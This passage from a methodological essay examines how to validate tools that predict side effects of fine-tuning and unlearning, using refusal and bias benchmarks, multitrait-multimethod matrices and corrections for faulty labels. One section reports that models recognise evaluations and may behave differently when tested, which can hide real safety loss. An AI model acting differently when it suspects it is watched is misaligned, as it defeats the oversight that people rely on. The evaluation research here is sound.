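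BBQ's positive value may be partly because the other bias benchmarks agree poorly with everything, including each other. The result is therefore stronger evidence that BBQ accuracy depends on reasoning than that it has nothing to do with bias. But even if the dependence is only partial, fine-tuning that weakens a model's reasoning can lower its BBQ accuracy, and anyone going by the benchmark's label would conclude that the model had become more biased even if its prejudices hadn't changed. Developers may not have another bias benchmark to check this against. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only one reported at the release of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

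### What "refusal got worse" can mean

Desai and colleagues don't take weak correlations between safety benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks are bad, because a concept may have several aspects that needn't correlate. Their example is the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health.

Even a single refusal benchmark can combine different behaviours. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed 81 models' answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. About half of its items are direct requests, a quarter put the request in a longer context, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text. Separate scores for these three groups predicted held-out answers better than any single score. Scores on the first two groups correlated at 0.79, but copyright scores correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues explain that reproducing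 a protected text depends mostly on whether the model has memorised it.

Combining copyright items and dangerous requests in one score can reverse a benchmark label. Suppose an intervention makes a model forget some song lyrics and also makes it slightly more willing to help with dangerous requests. Its pass rate rises from 50 to 70 percent on the 100 copyright items and falls from 80 to 75 percent on the other 298. The total pass rate rises from 72.5 to 73.7 percent, so the intervention would be labeled as causing no loss of refusal.

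Choosing another benchmark can change the label too. *SSP-Bench* compared existing refusal tests with a dynamic benchmark, which generates its prompts instead of reusing a fixed list. One test had a correlation of 0.68 with it and another −0.06. Some safety benchmarks do agree well. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that, after adjusting for general knowledge, AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks. The paper also shows that correlations based on only a few models can be misleading. AgentHarm and another safety benchmark had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18 models.

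A side-effect label should say which requests the model now refuses less often, such as HarmBench's direct requests, and how the researcher scored the answers. "Refusal got worse" is too broad if the evidence comes from one benchmark. Researchers who average several benchmarks, as Yoshida and colleagues did for their introspection adapter, should also report the result for each benchmark.

Refusals can distort knowledge scores as well. Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that Kassem and colleagues used to check their unlearning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions. An intervention that only taught a model to refuse such questions would lower its score, just as removing the knowledge would.

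### Differences between models and changes within one

All these correlations compare different models, whereas a side effect is a change within one model. Benchmark scores can be related differently in the two cases. One developer might train its models to be strict about weapons and lenient about harassment, while another does the opposite. Scores on a weapons benchmark and a harassment benchmark would then be negatively correlated across their models. But if fine-tuning weakened refusals in general, both scores would fall in every model.

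Scores that rise together across models may still change separately when a single model is modified. Larger models tend to know more about both chemistry and law, so their scores on the two subjects rise together. Unlearning doesn't make a model smaller, and it may remove knowledge of chemistry while leaving knowledge of law intact. So although Desai and colleagues failed to separate knowledge from reasoning, an intervention might still damage one without the other. Harmon and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions reduced their general knowledge but improved their mathematics, which suggests that such uneven changes do occur.

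A benchmark that is useless for ranking models may still be good at detecting a decline. Stewart and colleagues set aside three refusal datasets because nearly every model passed nearly every item, with average pass rates of 92 to 94 percent. If a model's pass rate on one of them fell from 93 to 60 percent after fine-tuning, the loss would be obvious, though the dataset would be poor at detecting an improvement.

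To find out which benchmarks agree about side effects, researchers would have to apply many interventions, measure how each one changes the scores on several benchmarks, and correlate those changes between benchmarks. Desai and colleagues tested each model only as released, so their data don't include the score changes needed for this comparison.

### Models that recognise a test

A benchmark's label is also accurate only if the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use, but models often represent the two situations differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using a model's activations, with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models studied. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". In a passage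 quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic says it left out full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on staged blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model often recognised them as tests.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on harmful requests from HarmBench. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the requests. This fell to 13.2 percent with an added statement that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2 percent with a statement that the situation was real. Both statements may have made the models more cautious, so the experiment doesn't show that models behave well only when they think someone is testing them.

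Some apparent test recognition is only recognition of a format. On prompts where benchmark-style formatting no longer showed which ones were tests, one Gemma model's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about the same as guessing. Nayan and colleagues found only weak links between most of their measures of recognition and its effects, so a single awareness score can't be used to correct a benchmark.

If test recognition affected the original and altered models equally, much of its effect would cancel out in the subtraction. The danger is that an intervention changes the recognition itself. Let q be the share of benchmark prompts that a model recognises as tests, t its rate of harmful answers when it does, and u its rate when it doesn't. The measured rate is

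measured rate = q × t + (1 − q) × u

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5 percent of the prompts it recognises as tests and 25 percent of the prompts it takes to be real. If it recognises 80 percent of a benchmark's prompts as tests, the measured rate of harmful answers is 9 percent. If fine-tuning lowers recognition to 30 percent and changes nothing else, the measured rate rises to 19 percent. A reader who trusted the benchmark's name would conclude that the model had become less safe, although its behaviour on prompts it takes to be real is the same. Similarly, an intervention that improved recognition could lower the measured rate and hide a real loss of safety.

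Training can make models better at recognising when they are being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models recognised tests better than their base models did, by 0.05 to 0.17 in AUROC. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Researchers can compare how often a model mentions this before and after an intervention, but a stable rate doesn't prove that recognition is unchanged, because models can recognise a test without saying so.

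## How would convergent and discriminant evidence for a tool be gathered?

A tool's predictions can match benchmark results for reasons that have little to do with the side effect, such as a shared scoring format. Psychologists guard against this problem by measuring several traits with several methods and examining all the correlations together. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced the table of these correlations, often called the MTMM matrix.

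Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same thing. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not track things it is not meant to measure. Campbell and Fiske argued that a new test needs both, because a test of one trait is of little use if it correlates just as strongly with tests of other traits.

### The matrix of 1959

Every score reflects both a trait and the procedure for measuring it. In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voice quality correlated at 0.63. Relying only on common sense, he judged this unreasonably high and blamed a halo effect, in which a general impression of a person influences every rating. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that a high correlation between two ratings can come from similar traits or from a shared method, and that telling these explanations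 apart takes at least two traits and two methods.

One of their examples, from a 1956 study by G. D. Mayo of 166 people, is small enough to show in full.

| | Peer rating: intelligence | Peer rating: effort | Objective measure: intelligence | Objective measure: effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer rating: intelligence | (0.85) | | | |
| Peer rating: effort | 0.66 | (0.84) | | |
| Objective measure: intelligence | **0.46** | 0.29 | | |
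| Objective measure: effort | 0.46 | **0.40** | 0.10 | |

The numbers in brackets form the reliability diagonal, which shows how well each measure agrees with a repeat of itself. Mayo gave no reliabilities for the objective measures. The bold numbers form the validity diagonal, where two methods measure the same trait. The other numbers are correlations between different traits, measured by the same method (0.66 and 0.10) or by different methods (0.46 and 0.29).

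Campbell and Fiske make four comparisons:

1. The validity values should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. This is the convergent evidence, and 0.46 and 0.40 provide it.
2. A validity value should be higher than the correlations in its row and column that share neither trait nor method. Peer-rated intelligence fails, because it correlates at 0.46 with objective intelligence and also at 0.46 with objective effort.
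3. A validity value should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The peer ratings fail again, since the two ratings correlate at 0.66 with each other.
4. The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever method measures them. Checking this takes at least three traits.

Few of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske found in the psychological literature did well. The method usually influenced the scores more than the trait did.

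### Designing the test for a side-effect tool

Psychologists compute these correlations across people, but researchers validating a side-effect tool would compute them across interventions. They would collect perhaps 200 fine-tuned, unlearned and edited models and their originals, and measure three side effects in each: lost knowledge, weaker refusal of harmful requests, and over-refusal. Campbell and Fiske advise including traits that should be independent of each other, and knowledge and refusal may be such a pair. Weaker refusal and over-refusal should be negatively correlated if both depend on a model's general readiness to refuse.

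Four methods would measure each side effect:

- The tool gives every intervention a score for each of the three kinds.
- A multiple-choice benchmark tests knowledge with exam questions, and refusal by asking the model to choose between a reply that helps and one that declines.
- An LLM judge scores the models' free responses to questions and requests.
- Human raters score free responses without knowing which model wrote them or what the tool and the judge concluded.

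Every method has to measure every side effect. If only the judge scored refusal and only multiple-choice questions tested knowledge, nobody could tell whether a difference in results came from the traits or the methods. Existing benchmarks rarely cover every combination of side effect and method, which is why Desai and colleagues had to adapt the matrix for their comparison.

The researchers would also repeat each measurement to fill in the reliability diagonal. They might retrain the tool's crosscoder from a different random start. They would split the benchmark's questions into halves, and for the free responses they would sample new answers and recruit a second panel of raters. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one continuum, with agreement between the most similar methods at one end and agreement between the most different methods at the other.

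The interventions need to vary in what they damage. Campbell and Fiske warn that a narrow range of scores lowers correlations, and that this does the most harm when the range is narrow for some traits and wide for others. If most of the interventions were biology unlearning, knowledge would vary a lot and refusal hardly at all. The tool would then look worse at detecting weaker refusal than lost knowledge, even if it was equally good at both.

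Human ratings are probably the most laborious part. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 151 people rate answers from 25 models, with a median of 37 ratings per model. The ratings of how guarded a model is, the trait closest to refusal, had a reliability of 0.62. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the factor by which the number of ratings has to grow to reach 0.80:

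k = 0.80 × (1 − 0.62) / (0.62 × (1 − 0.80)) ≈ 2.45

That is about 91 ratings per model, or roughly 19,000 for 213 interventions, the number of fine-tuned models that Yoshida and colleagues collected. Contreras paid $2.50 for a session of six ratings, so these would cost about $8,000. A real study would need more ratings because changes are noisier than levels, but the cost is small compared with training a frontier model.

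### A worked example

All the numbers in the next table are invented. The first letter of each code is the method (T for the tool, B for the benchmark, J for the LLM judge, H for human raters), and the second is the side effect (K for lost knowledge, R for weaker refusal, O for over-refusal).

| | TK | TR | TO | BK | BR | BO | JK | JR | JO | HK | HR | HO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
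| TK | (0.91) | | | | | | | | | | | |
| TR | 0.80 | (0.88) | | | | | | | | | | |
| TO | 0.75 | 0.73 | (0.86) | | | | | | | | | |
| BK | **0.46** | 0.32 | 0.30 | (0.72) | | | | | | | | |
| BR | 0.29 | **0.28** | 0.25 | 0.26 | (0.61) | | | | | | | |
| BO | 0.04 | 0.03 | **0.03** | 0.11 | −0.02 | (0.58) | | | | | | |
| JK | **0.49** | 0.35 | 0.33 | **0.62** | 0.19 | 0.03 | (0.76) | | | | | |
| JR | 0.44 | **0.42** | 0.38 | 0.26 | **0.51** | −0.21 | 0.39 | (0.88) | | | | |
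| JO | 0.06 | 0.04 | **0.05** | 0.04 | −0.21 | **0.31** | 0.13 | −0.21 | (0.81) | | | |
| HK | **0.42** | 0.29 | 0.28 | **0.57** | 0.16 | 0.02 | **0.56** | 0.24 | 0.03 | (0.68) | | |
| HR | 0.42 | **0.40** | 0.36 | 0.25 | **0.50** | −0.21 | 0.28 | **0.74** | −0.31 | 0.32 | (0.83) | |
| HO | 0.04 | 0.02 | **0.03** | 0.02 | −0.20 | **0.28** | 0.03 | −0.29 | **0.43** | 0.10 | −0.22 | (0.74) |

The tool's score for weaker refusal correlates at 0.40 with the human ratings of weaker refusal, so the tool passes the first comparison. A paper that reported only this correlation could fairly call it moderate agreement.

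It fails the second because the human ratings of weaker refusal correlate at 0.42 with the tool's score for lost knowledge, so that score predicts the ratings just as well as the tool's score for weaker refusal does. It fails the third by a wide margin, because its score for weaker refusal correlates at 0.80 with its score for lost knowledge and at 0.73 with its score for over-refusal. Measurement error doesn't explain the gap. The standard correction, which divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, raises 0.40 to 0.47 and 0.80 to 0.89.

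The fourth comparison is less clear. In the human ratings, models that refuse fewer harmful requests also tend to refuse fewer harmless ones, with a correlation of −0.22. The tool's predictions show the opposite relationship, with a correlation of 0.73. Yet the three correlations between side effects have the same order in both sets: knowledge with refusal is the highest, then knowledge with over-refusal, then refusal with over-refusal. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an index of pattern similarity, the correlation between the two sets of values, which would be 0.94 here. With only three traits, such an index can easily be high by chance. Marsh and colleagues also list a fifth guideline, which compares the average levels. The average correlation is 0.76 for the tool and 0.07 for the human raters, a difference that the index does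 not measure.

The tool does slightly better on lost knowledge. Its validity values there are between 0.42 and 0.49, and it passes the second comparison against the benchmark and the judge but ties against the human raters. Its over-refusal score does not agree with any measure outside the tool.

The rest of the table helps to locate the fault. When two methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske ask whether both methods are inadequate, only one is, or the trait is not a single thing. Here the judge and the human raters correlate at 0.74 on weaker refusal, which is higher than every correlation it must exceed. Two methods can therefore measure weaker refusal and distinguish it from the other side effects, so the tool needs work.

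### Does the tool only measure how much the model changed?

A tool could produce these numbers without detecting anything about refusal. A large intervention changes a model's activations almost everywhere, which could raise all of the tool's scores. Large interventions also tend to do more damage, so the scores would correlate with the human ratings.

To test this explanation, researchers need a separate measure of overall change. One option is the average difference between the two models' next-word probabilities on ordinary text. Suppose this measure, C, correlates at 0.70 with the tool's score for weaker refusal, T, and at 0.55 with the human ratings, H. The partial correlation is the correlation that remains between T and H when C is held constant:

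r(TH, given C) = (r(TH) − r(TC) × r(HC)) / √((1 − r(TC)²) × (1 − r(HC)²))

= (0.40 − 0.70 × 0.55) / √(0.51 × 0.6975)

= 0.015 / 0.596 ≈ 0.03

Controlling for intervention size removes nearly all the agreement. With 213 interventions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the partial correlation would run from about −0.11 to 0.16. Among interventions of the same size, the tool would be almost no help in identifying which ones had weakened refusals.

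The tool could still rank interventions by risk. Campbell and Fiske note that an influence one tester wants to exclude may be the trait another tester wants to measure. A developer who only wants to know which of fifty fine-tuned models to examine first might be satisfied with a measure of overall change. But that developer could measure C directly, without training a crosscoder on 200 million tokens.

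Partial correlations can also mislead. If C, the measure of overall change, includes a model's responses to harmful requests, it partly measures weaker refusal, and holding it constant removes some of the effect that the tool should detect. Researchers should therefore measure C on text without such requests. If C is noisy, some of the influence of overall change remains even when C is held constant.

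*EviDial* (2026), a paper on predicting depression with language models, shows how much a general level can matter. Its matrix has nine symptoms as traits and five protocols as methods, and the scores record whether each symptom can be assessed. The average correlation was 0.74 for the same symptom under different protocols and 0.31 for different symptoms under the same protocol. After the researchers subtracted each participant's average, the first figure fell to 0.62 and the second to −0.07. The positive correlation between symptoms therefore came from differences in the participants' general levels.

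Subtracting the average side-effect score from each score would work badly, because the adjusted scores must add up to zero, which makes them negatively correlated on average. With three adjusted scores that vary equally, the average correlation is −0.5. Using a separate measure of overall change avoids this.

*EviDial* also shows the danger of mixing groups. Before the subtraction, the two average correlations were 0.84 and 0.51 in the Chinese-language data and 0.55 and 0.05 in the English-language data. A matrix that combines unlearning with ordinary fine-tuning might likewise describe neither accurately, so researchers should also compute a separate matrix for each.

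### How many interventions are enough?

The precision of every number in the matrix depends on the number of interventions. Adding benchmark questions makes each score more reliable, but it doesn't add cases in which the tool could be right or wrong. To get a confidence interval for a correlation r across n interventions, statisticians convert it to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.40, z is 0.424. With five interventions the standard error is 0.707, so z could be anywhere between −0.96 and 1.81. Converting these limits back gives the first row of the table.

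| Number of interventions | 95% confidence interval for r = 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.75 to 0.95 |
| 25 | 0.01 to 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.14 to 0.61 |
| 124 | 0.24 to 0.54 |
| 213 | 0.28 to 0.51 |

With five models, a correlation of 0.40 could come from a nearly perfect tool or from one that is usually wrong. MNEME's main experiment has only three unlearned models, and with three the standard error is infinite. Having scores on 57 MMLU subjects doesn't make up for this, because the scores all come from the same three interventions.

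Comparing two correlations takes more data than showing that one of them is above zero. Even 213 interventions couldn't separate the 0.40 and 0.42 in the worked example, so the second comparison gives no sign that the tool does better on the right side effect. That many interventions can separate 0.40 from 0.80, since the interval for 0.80 runs from 0.75 to 0.84. Campbell and Fiske called the sampling error "appreciable" in their best data set, which covered 124 people, and warned that it can make valid measures look invalid when traits are closely related.

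These intervals also assume that the interventions are independent. Yoshida and colleagues' 213 models were built on only two original models, and several could share training data. Desai and colleagues allowed for such similarities by resampling whole families of models, instead of single models, when they calculated their confidence intervals. Two original models provide too few families to resample this way, so a study of side effects should include many original models.

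### Negative controls

A full matrix is a large project, but researchers can get some discriminant evidence with much less work by using negative controls. These are cases known to have no side effect of a given kind, so if a tool predicts one, it has raised a false alarm. MNEME's tests for harmful behaviour contained almost no unaffected cases, so they couldn't show whether it raises false alarms.

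The easiest control is an exact copy of the original model. If a tool flags weaker refusal in the copy, the flag comes from noise in the tool. A harder control is an intervention that changes the model substantially but not what it refuses, such as training it to answer in verse while declining the same requests as before. A tool that only measures overall change would pass the first control but wrongly flag weaker refusal in the second.

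Unless the control is an exact copy, someone has to show that the side effect is absent. This requires enough prompts to rule out any important change, as with the label "not affected", and preferably human raters. Otherwise, an apparent false alarm on the control could be a correct detection.

A few controls don't prove much. If a tool raises no false alarms on n controls, the 95 percent upper limit u for its false-alarm rate is the solution of

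(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05

For 20 controls, u is about 14 percent. It takes 59 controls without a single false alarm to bring the limit below 5 percent.

Researchers can also use the interventions as controls for one another by comparing the tool's report on each intervention with the side effects of the others. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models playing 75 well-known people and characters. They tried to identify each persona by matching its behaviour to the 75 self-descriptions. They succeeded in 15 percent of cases when the behaviour consisted of choices in set scenarios and in 10 percent when it consisted of free text, compared with 1.3 percent expected by chance. The same test would expose a tool that writes much the same report about every fine-tuned model. Researchers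 should compare the shape of the profiles and ignore their average level, so that the size of the intervention alone can't produce a match.

### What matrices have shown about language models

Nobody seems to have published a full matrix for a side-effect tool, but researchers have used the method on language models for several years, mostly to study personality tests. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave two questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, to 18 models. Each model answered 1,250 times under different short biographies and instructions, and the researchers correlated the two sets of results across these simulated profiles. The average correlation between scores for the same trait was 0.90 for GPT-4o and about zero for the Llama 2 models without instruction training.

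The researchers also required same-trait correlations to exceed different-trait correlations by an average of at least 0.40. GPT-4o passed with 0.48, but GPT-3.5 Turbo failed with 0.28. Its same-trait correlation was high, at 0.84, so the failure would not have shown up in convergent evidence alone. But both methods were rating scales filled in by the same model, so in Campbell and Fiske's terms the high correlations are closer to reliability than to validity. The correlations also describe variation between prompts within one model, while a side-effect study needs variation between interventions.

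Contreras used more varied methods. He wrote 300 questionnaire items about behaviours typical of language models, such as refusing too often, and gave them to 25 models. The answers grouped into five traits, each with a reliability of at least 0.93. He then compared these self-reports with ratings by humans and LLM judges of the models' answers to ordinary prompts. The human and LLM ratings correlated at 0.51 on average. The self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09, so the models described themselves consistently but mostly inaccurately. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40.

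For responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, he found that self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings and at 0.18 with the human ratings. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't weaken the correlation with the judges' ratings. The difference between the two correlations was just significant (p = 0.042) without correction for the other traits, so the evidence is only suggestive. It still casts doubt on any tool that questions the altered model and then checks the answers with an LLM judge, as Yoshida and colleagues do. Such a tool could score well because models share ideas about what a good assistant sounds like.

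Contreras also correlated his five traits with the Big Five, the standard set of human personality traits. The largest of the 25 correlations was 0.53, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. He writes that with 25 models the correlation matrix has "almost no resolving power" for individual correlations, and estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

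Zhang and colleagues had more cases and used three methods: a self-rating, choices in set scenarios, and free text scored by an LLM judge. For the 75 well-known personas, 99 percent of tests passed the first comparison, 79 percent the second and 71 percent the third, while 68 percent passed all three. On two sets of personas built from real chatbot conversations, 75 and 63 percent passed all three. Pass rates varied widely between traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination passed the third comparison only 18 percent of the time. A single pass rate for a side-effect tool could likewise hide a complete failure on refusal.

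Low correlations between different traits in the matrix are evidence that a tool distinguishes those traits only if scores for the same trait correlate highly across methods, because random scores would also correlate weakly. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two automated ways of profiling users. Scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average, and scores for different traits were about as weakly correlated. The paper still takes the second result as a sign that neither method confuses distinct traits.

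Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, arrange nine measures of model behaviour in what they call an MTMM matrix. Its cells contain the names of the measures instead of correlations. Each method also appears with only one trait (paraphrased prompts, for instance, test only instability), so the matrix can't separate the effect of a method from the effect of a trait.

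### Objections to the matrix

Critics complain that the matrix has no clear cut-offs. Campbell and Fiske did not say how large a validity value should be or how many exceptions are acceptable, and they considered summary statistics inappropriate at that stage. They wanted researchers to use the matrix to decide which methods to replace and which concepts to define more precisely. That helps someone building a tool, but a developer deciding whether to rely on one needs a yes-or-no answer. Researchers can set their own thresholds, as Serapio-García and colleagues did with 0.40, provided they do so before seeing the results. They can also report a confidence interval for each difference between correlations, which is more informative than a count of the comparisons that passed.

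Another objection is that the methods are never fully independent. Campbell and Fiske accepted this, and even their best data set had the problem. Clinical psychology students rated themselves and their teammates, and staff rated the students after seeing both sets of ratings. For assertiveness, staff ratings correlated with teammate ratings at 0.71, but teammate ratings correlated with self-ratings at only 0.46. Part of the difference may be due to staff having seen the teammate ratings, so Campbell and Fiske gave most weight to the comparison between teammate ratings and self-ratings.

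They also argued that the second comparison still works when methods overlap. An influence that two methods share across all their scores raises the validity values and the other correlations between those methods together, so the validity values should still be higher. This holds only if the influence affects every trait. A tool trained on an LLM judge's scores, like Yoshida and colleagues' adapter, can learn mistakes that the judge makes only about refusal, and these would look like valid agreement in the matrix. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since one model produced all three of their profiles.

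Human ratings help because they don't come from benchmarks, but they have their own faults. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treated human raters as methods and qualities of a summary, such as coherence and relevance, as traits. They found that the ratings did not properly separate the qualities. The human ratings in a side-effect study should therefore have to pass the same comparisons as the tool.

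The most technical dispute is about factor models. These try to divide each score into parts, as *Evaluating the quality of survey and administrative data with generalized multitrait-multimethod models* (2015) sets out:

score = λ × trait + γ × method + random error

The estimates of λ and γ would show how much of a tool's score comes from the side effect and how much from the tool itself, but the data may not determine them. With two traits and two methods, there are 6 correlations and 10 unknowns, so many sets of estimates fit equally well. The worked example has 66 correlations and 33 unknowns, which should be enough to determine the estimates. But Marsh and colleagues report that, even with enough correlations, fitting the fullest version of the model often produces no solution or an impossible one, such as a negative variance, including on data simulated to fit it. Simpler versions are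 more stable but restrict how methods can affect scores, and experts don't agree on which version to use.

A statistical model can produce estimates and still fit badly. The factor model behind Contreras's five traits scored 0.65 on a fit index where 1 is perfect, well below the usual standard. Contreras relied instead on finding the same five traits in a separate half of each language model's answers. This shows that the traits are stable for these 25 language models, but not that they would appear in others.

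Marsh and colleagues propose a compromise. They measure every combination of trait and method with several indicators, estimate the correlations with measurement error removed, and then formally test each of Campbell and Fiske's comparisons. Their demonstration uses data from 18,047 students, far more cases than any collection of interventions is likely to contain. For a few hundred interventions, it seems safer to report the raw matrix with its reliabilities and compute confidence intervals by resampling the interventions.

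Even a tool that passes every comparison has discriminant evidence only for the traits in the matrix. Campbell and Fiske compare this to the impossibility of proving that something doesn't exist, because a measure of A may differ from measures of B and C and still turn out to measure D. An obvious risk is that a measure of refusal actually measures incoherent writing, which distorted the safety scores in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, so coherence would be a sensible fourth trait.

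## Can a tool's true accuracy be worked out from faulty labels?

Doctors often have to evaluate a new diagnostic test without knowing for certain which patients are ill. The most accurate existing test may be too expensive or invasive to give to everyone, and for some diseases no perfect test exists. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on this problem. Some of the methods it describes correct for the known error rates of an imperfect test, while others combine several imperfect tests. Benchmark labels are also imperfect, so researchers can borrow these methods if their assumptions hold for language models.

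In medicine, a test's sensitivity (the same measure as recall) is the share of ill people it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative.

### How label errors change a tool's score

Suppose an intervention affects 200 out of 1,000 categories of behaviour, or 20 percent, and the benchmark labels have a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. The labels correctly mark 160 of the 200 affected categories and miss 40. They also wrongly mark 80 of the 800 unaffected categories as affected.

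A perfect tool flags exactly the 200 affected categories. It agrees with the labels on 160 affected and 720 unaffected categories, so its accuracy appears to be 88 percent. Its precision appears to be 160 out of 200, or 80 percent. The labels mark 240 categories as affected, so its recall appears to be 160 out of 240, or 67 percent.

A tool that agrees with every benchmark label appears perfect, but its true accuracy is 88 percent because it repeats all 120 of the labels' errors.

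Most tools fall between these extremes. The table adds two invented tools, each with a true recall of 70 percent and a true specificity of 90 percent. The first tool's errors are unrelated to the labels' errors, while the second shares some of them. The second tool flags 124 of the 160 effects that the labels catch but only 16 of the 40 they miss. It also wrongly flags 20 of the 80 unaffected categories that the labels get wrong and 60 of the 720 that they get right. Each cell gives the apparent percentage, with the true one in brackets.

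| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 88 (100) | 80 (100) | 67 (100) |
| Copies the labels | 100 (88) | 100 (67) | 100 (80) |
| Unrelated errors | 78 (86) | 55 (64) | 50 (70) |
| Some shared errors | 83 (86) | 65 (64) | 60 (70) |

Anyone who chose a tool by its agreement with the benchmark would choose the copy over the perfect tool. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes the same pattern for classifiers in general. Errors in the labels commonly make a classifier look worse than it is when they are unrelated to its own errors, and make it look better when the two are strongly correlated.

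### Correcting for known error rates

The labels also get the prevalence wrong, since they mark 24 percent of categories as affected instead of 20. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave a correction for this. If π is the true prevalence, a the labels' sensitivity and b their specificity, the share of categories marked as affected is

p = πa + (1 − π)(1 − b)

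Solving for π gives

π = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

In the example, this is (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.14/0.70, the correct 20 percent. The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels no better than chance. A small J makes the estimate very unstable.

Similar algebra corrects a tool's recall. Let N be the number of categories, P the number that the labels mark as affected, T the number that the tool flags, and X the number on which both agree that there is an effect. Then

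true recall = (X − (1 − b)T) / (P − (1 − b)N)

For the tool with unrelated errors, this gives (120 − 22) / (240 − 100), or 70 percent, which is correct. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares several corrections of this kind and notes that they require known error rates and independent errors.

Small mistakes about the labels' specificity change the corrected recall a lot. With the same counts, it would be 97 percent if the specificity were 85 percent, and 57 percent if it were 95 percent. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan in the Interpretation*, a medical study of software that reads brain scans, deals with this by recalculating the software's accuracy for a range of plausible error rates and reporting all the results. Researchers could do the same for side-effect tools, since nobody knows a benchmark's error rates exactly.

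The formula overestimates recall when a tool shares the labels' errors, because it counts the agreement those errors produce as accuracy. For the tool that shares some of the errors, X is 144, and the formula raises the recall estimate from 60 percent, which was too low, to 87 percent, which is too high. For the tool that copies the labels, the corrected recall is 154 percent, which is easy to recognize as wrong because recall cannot exceed 100 percent.

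Side-effect tools often share errors with their labels because both depend on the same LLM judge, as with Yoshida and colleagues' adapter, or the same prompts, as with Wang and colleagues' forecasts. If those prompts don't trigger a side effect, the tool and the labels both miss it. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, describes a similar problem with software that looks for infections at the roots of teeth. When experts label the same X-rays that the software reads, agreement can show that the software finds what is visible in the image, but not that it detects the disease.

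Faulty labels can also bias comparisons between tools. In simulations of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found strong bias in the difference between two tests' sensitivity and specificity only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other test's were not. Comparing Yoshida and colleagues' adapter with MNEME on the adapter's own labels would meet this condition.

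### Correcting an LLM judge

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied Rogan and Gladen's formula to LLM judges. Researchers estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample of answers that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, it reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99 percent of trials, but their average width was 18 to 27 percentage points.

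Since people have to label answers anyway, researchers could skip the judge and use only the human labels. Lee and colleagues calculated when the judge is worth adding. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85 percent even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena reached the required accuracy, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

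That calculation assumes an unlimited number of cases for the judge to score, which side-effect studies don't have. MMLU, for example, has only 57 subjects, so an estimated prevalence of 20 percent would be uncertain by about 16 points in either direction, even if we knew the labels' error rates exactly.

The correction also needs enough human labels of both kinds. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an LLM judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, it had only three labels for estimating the judge's specificity, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, the formula gives a prevalence of zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity. The correction may hardly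 matter when the judge is more accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a judge with a sensitivity of 87.1 percent and a specificity of 96.8 percent, and its main conclusions stayed the same.

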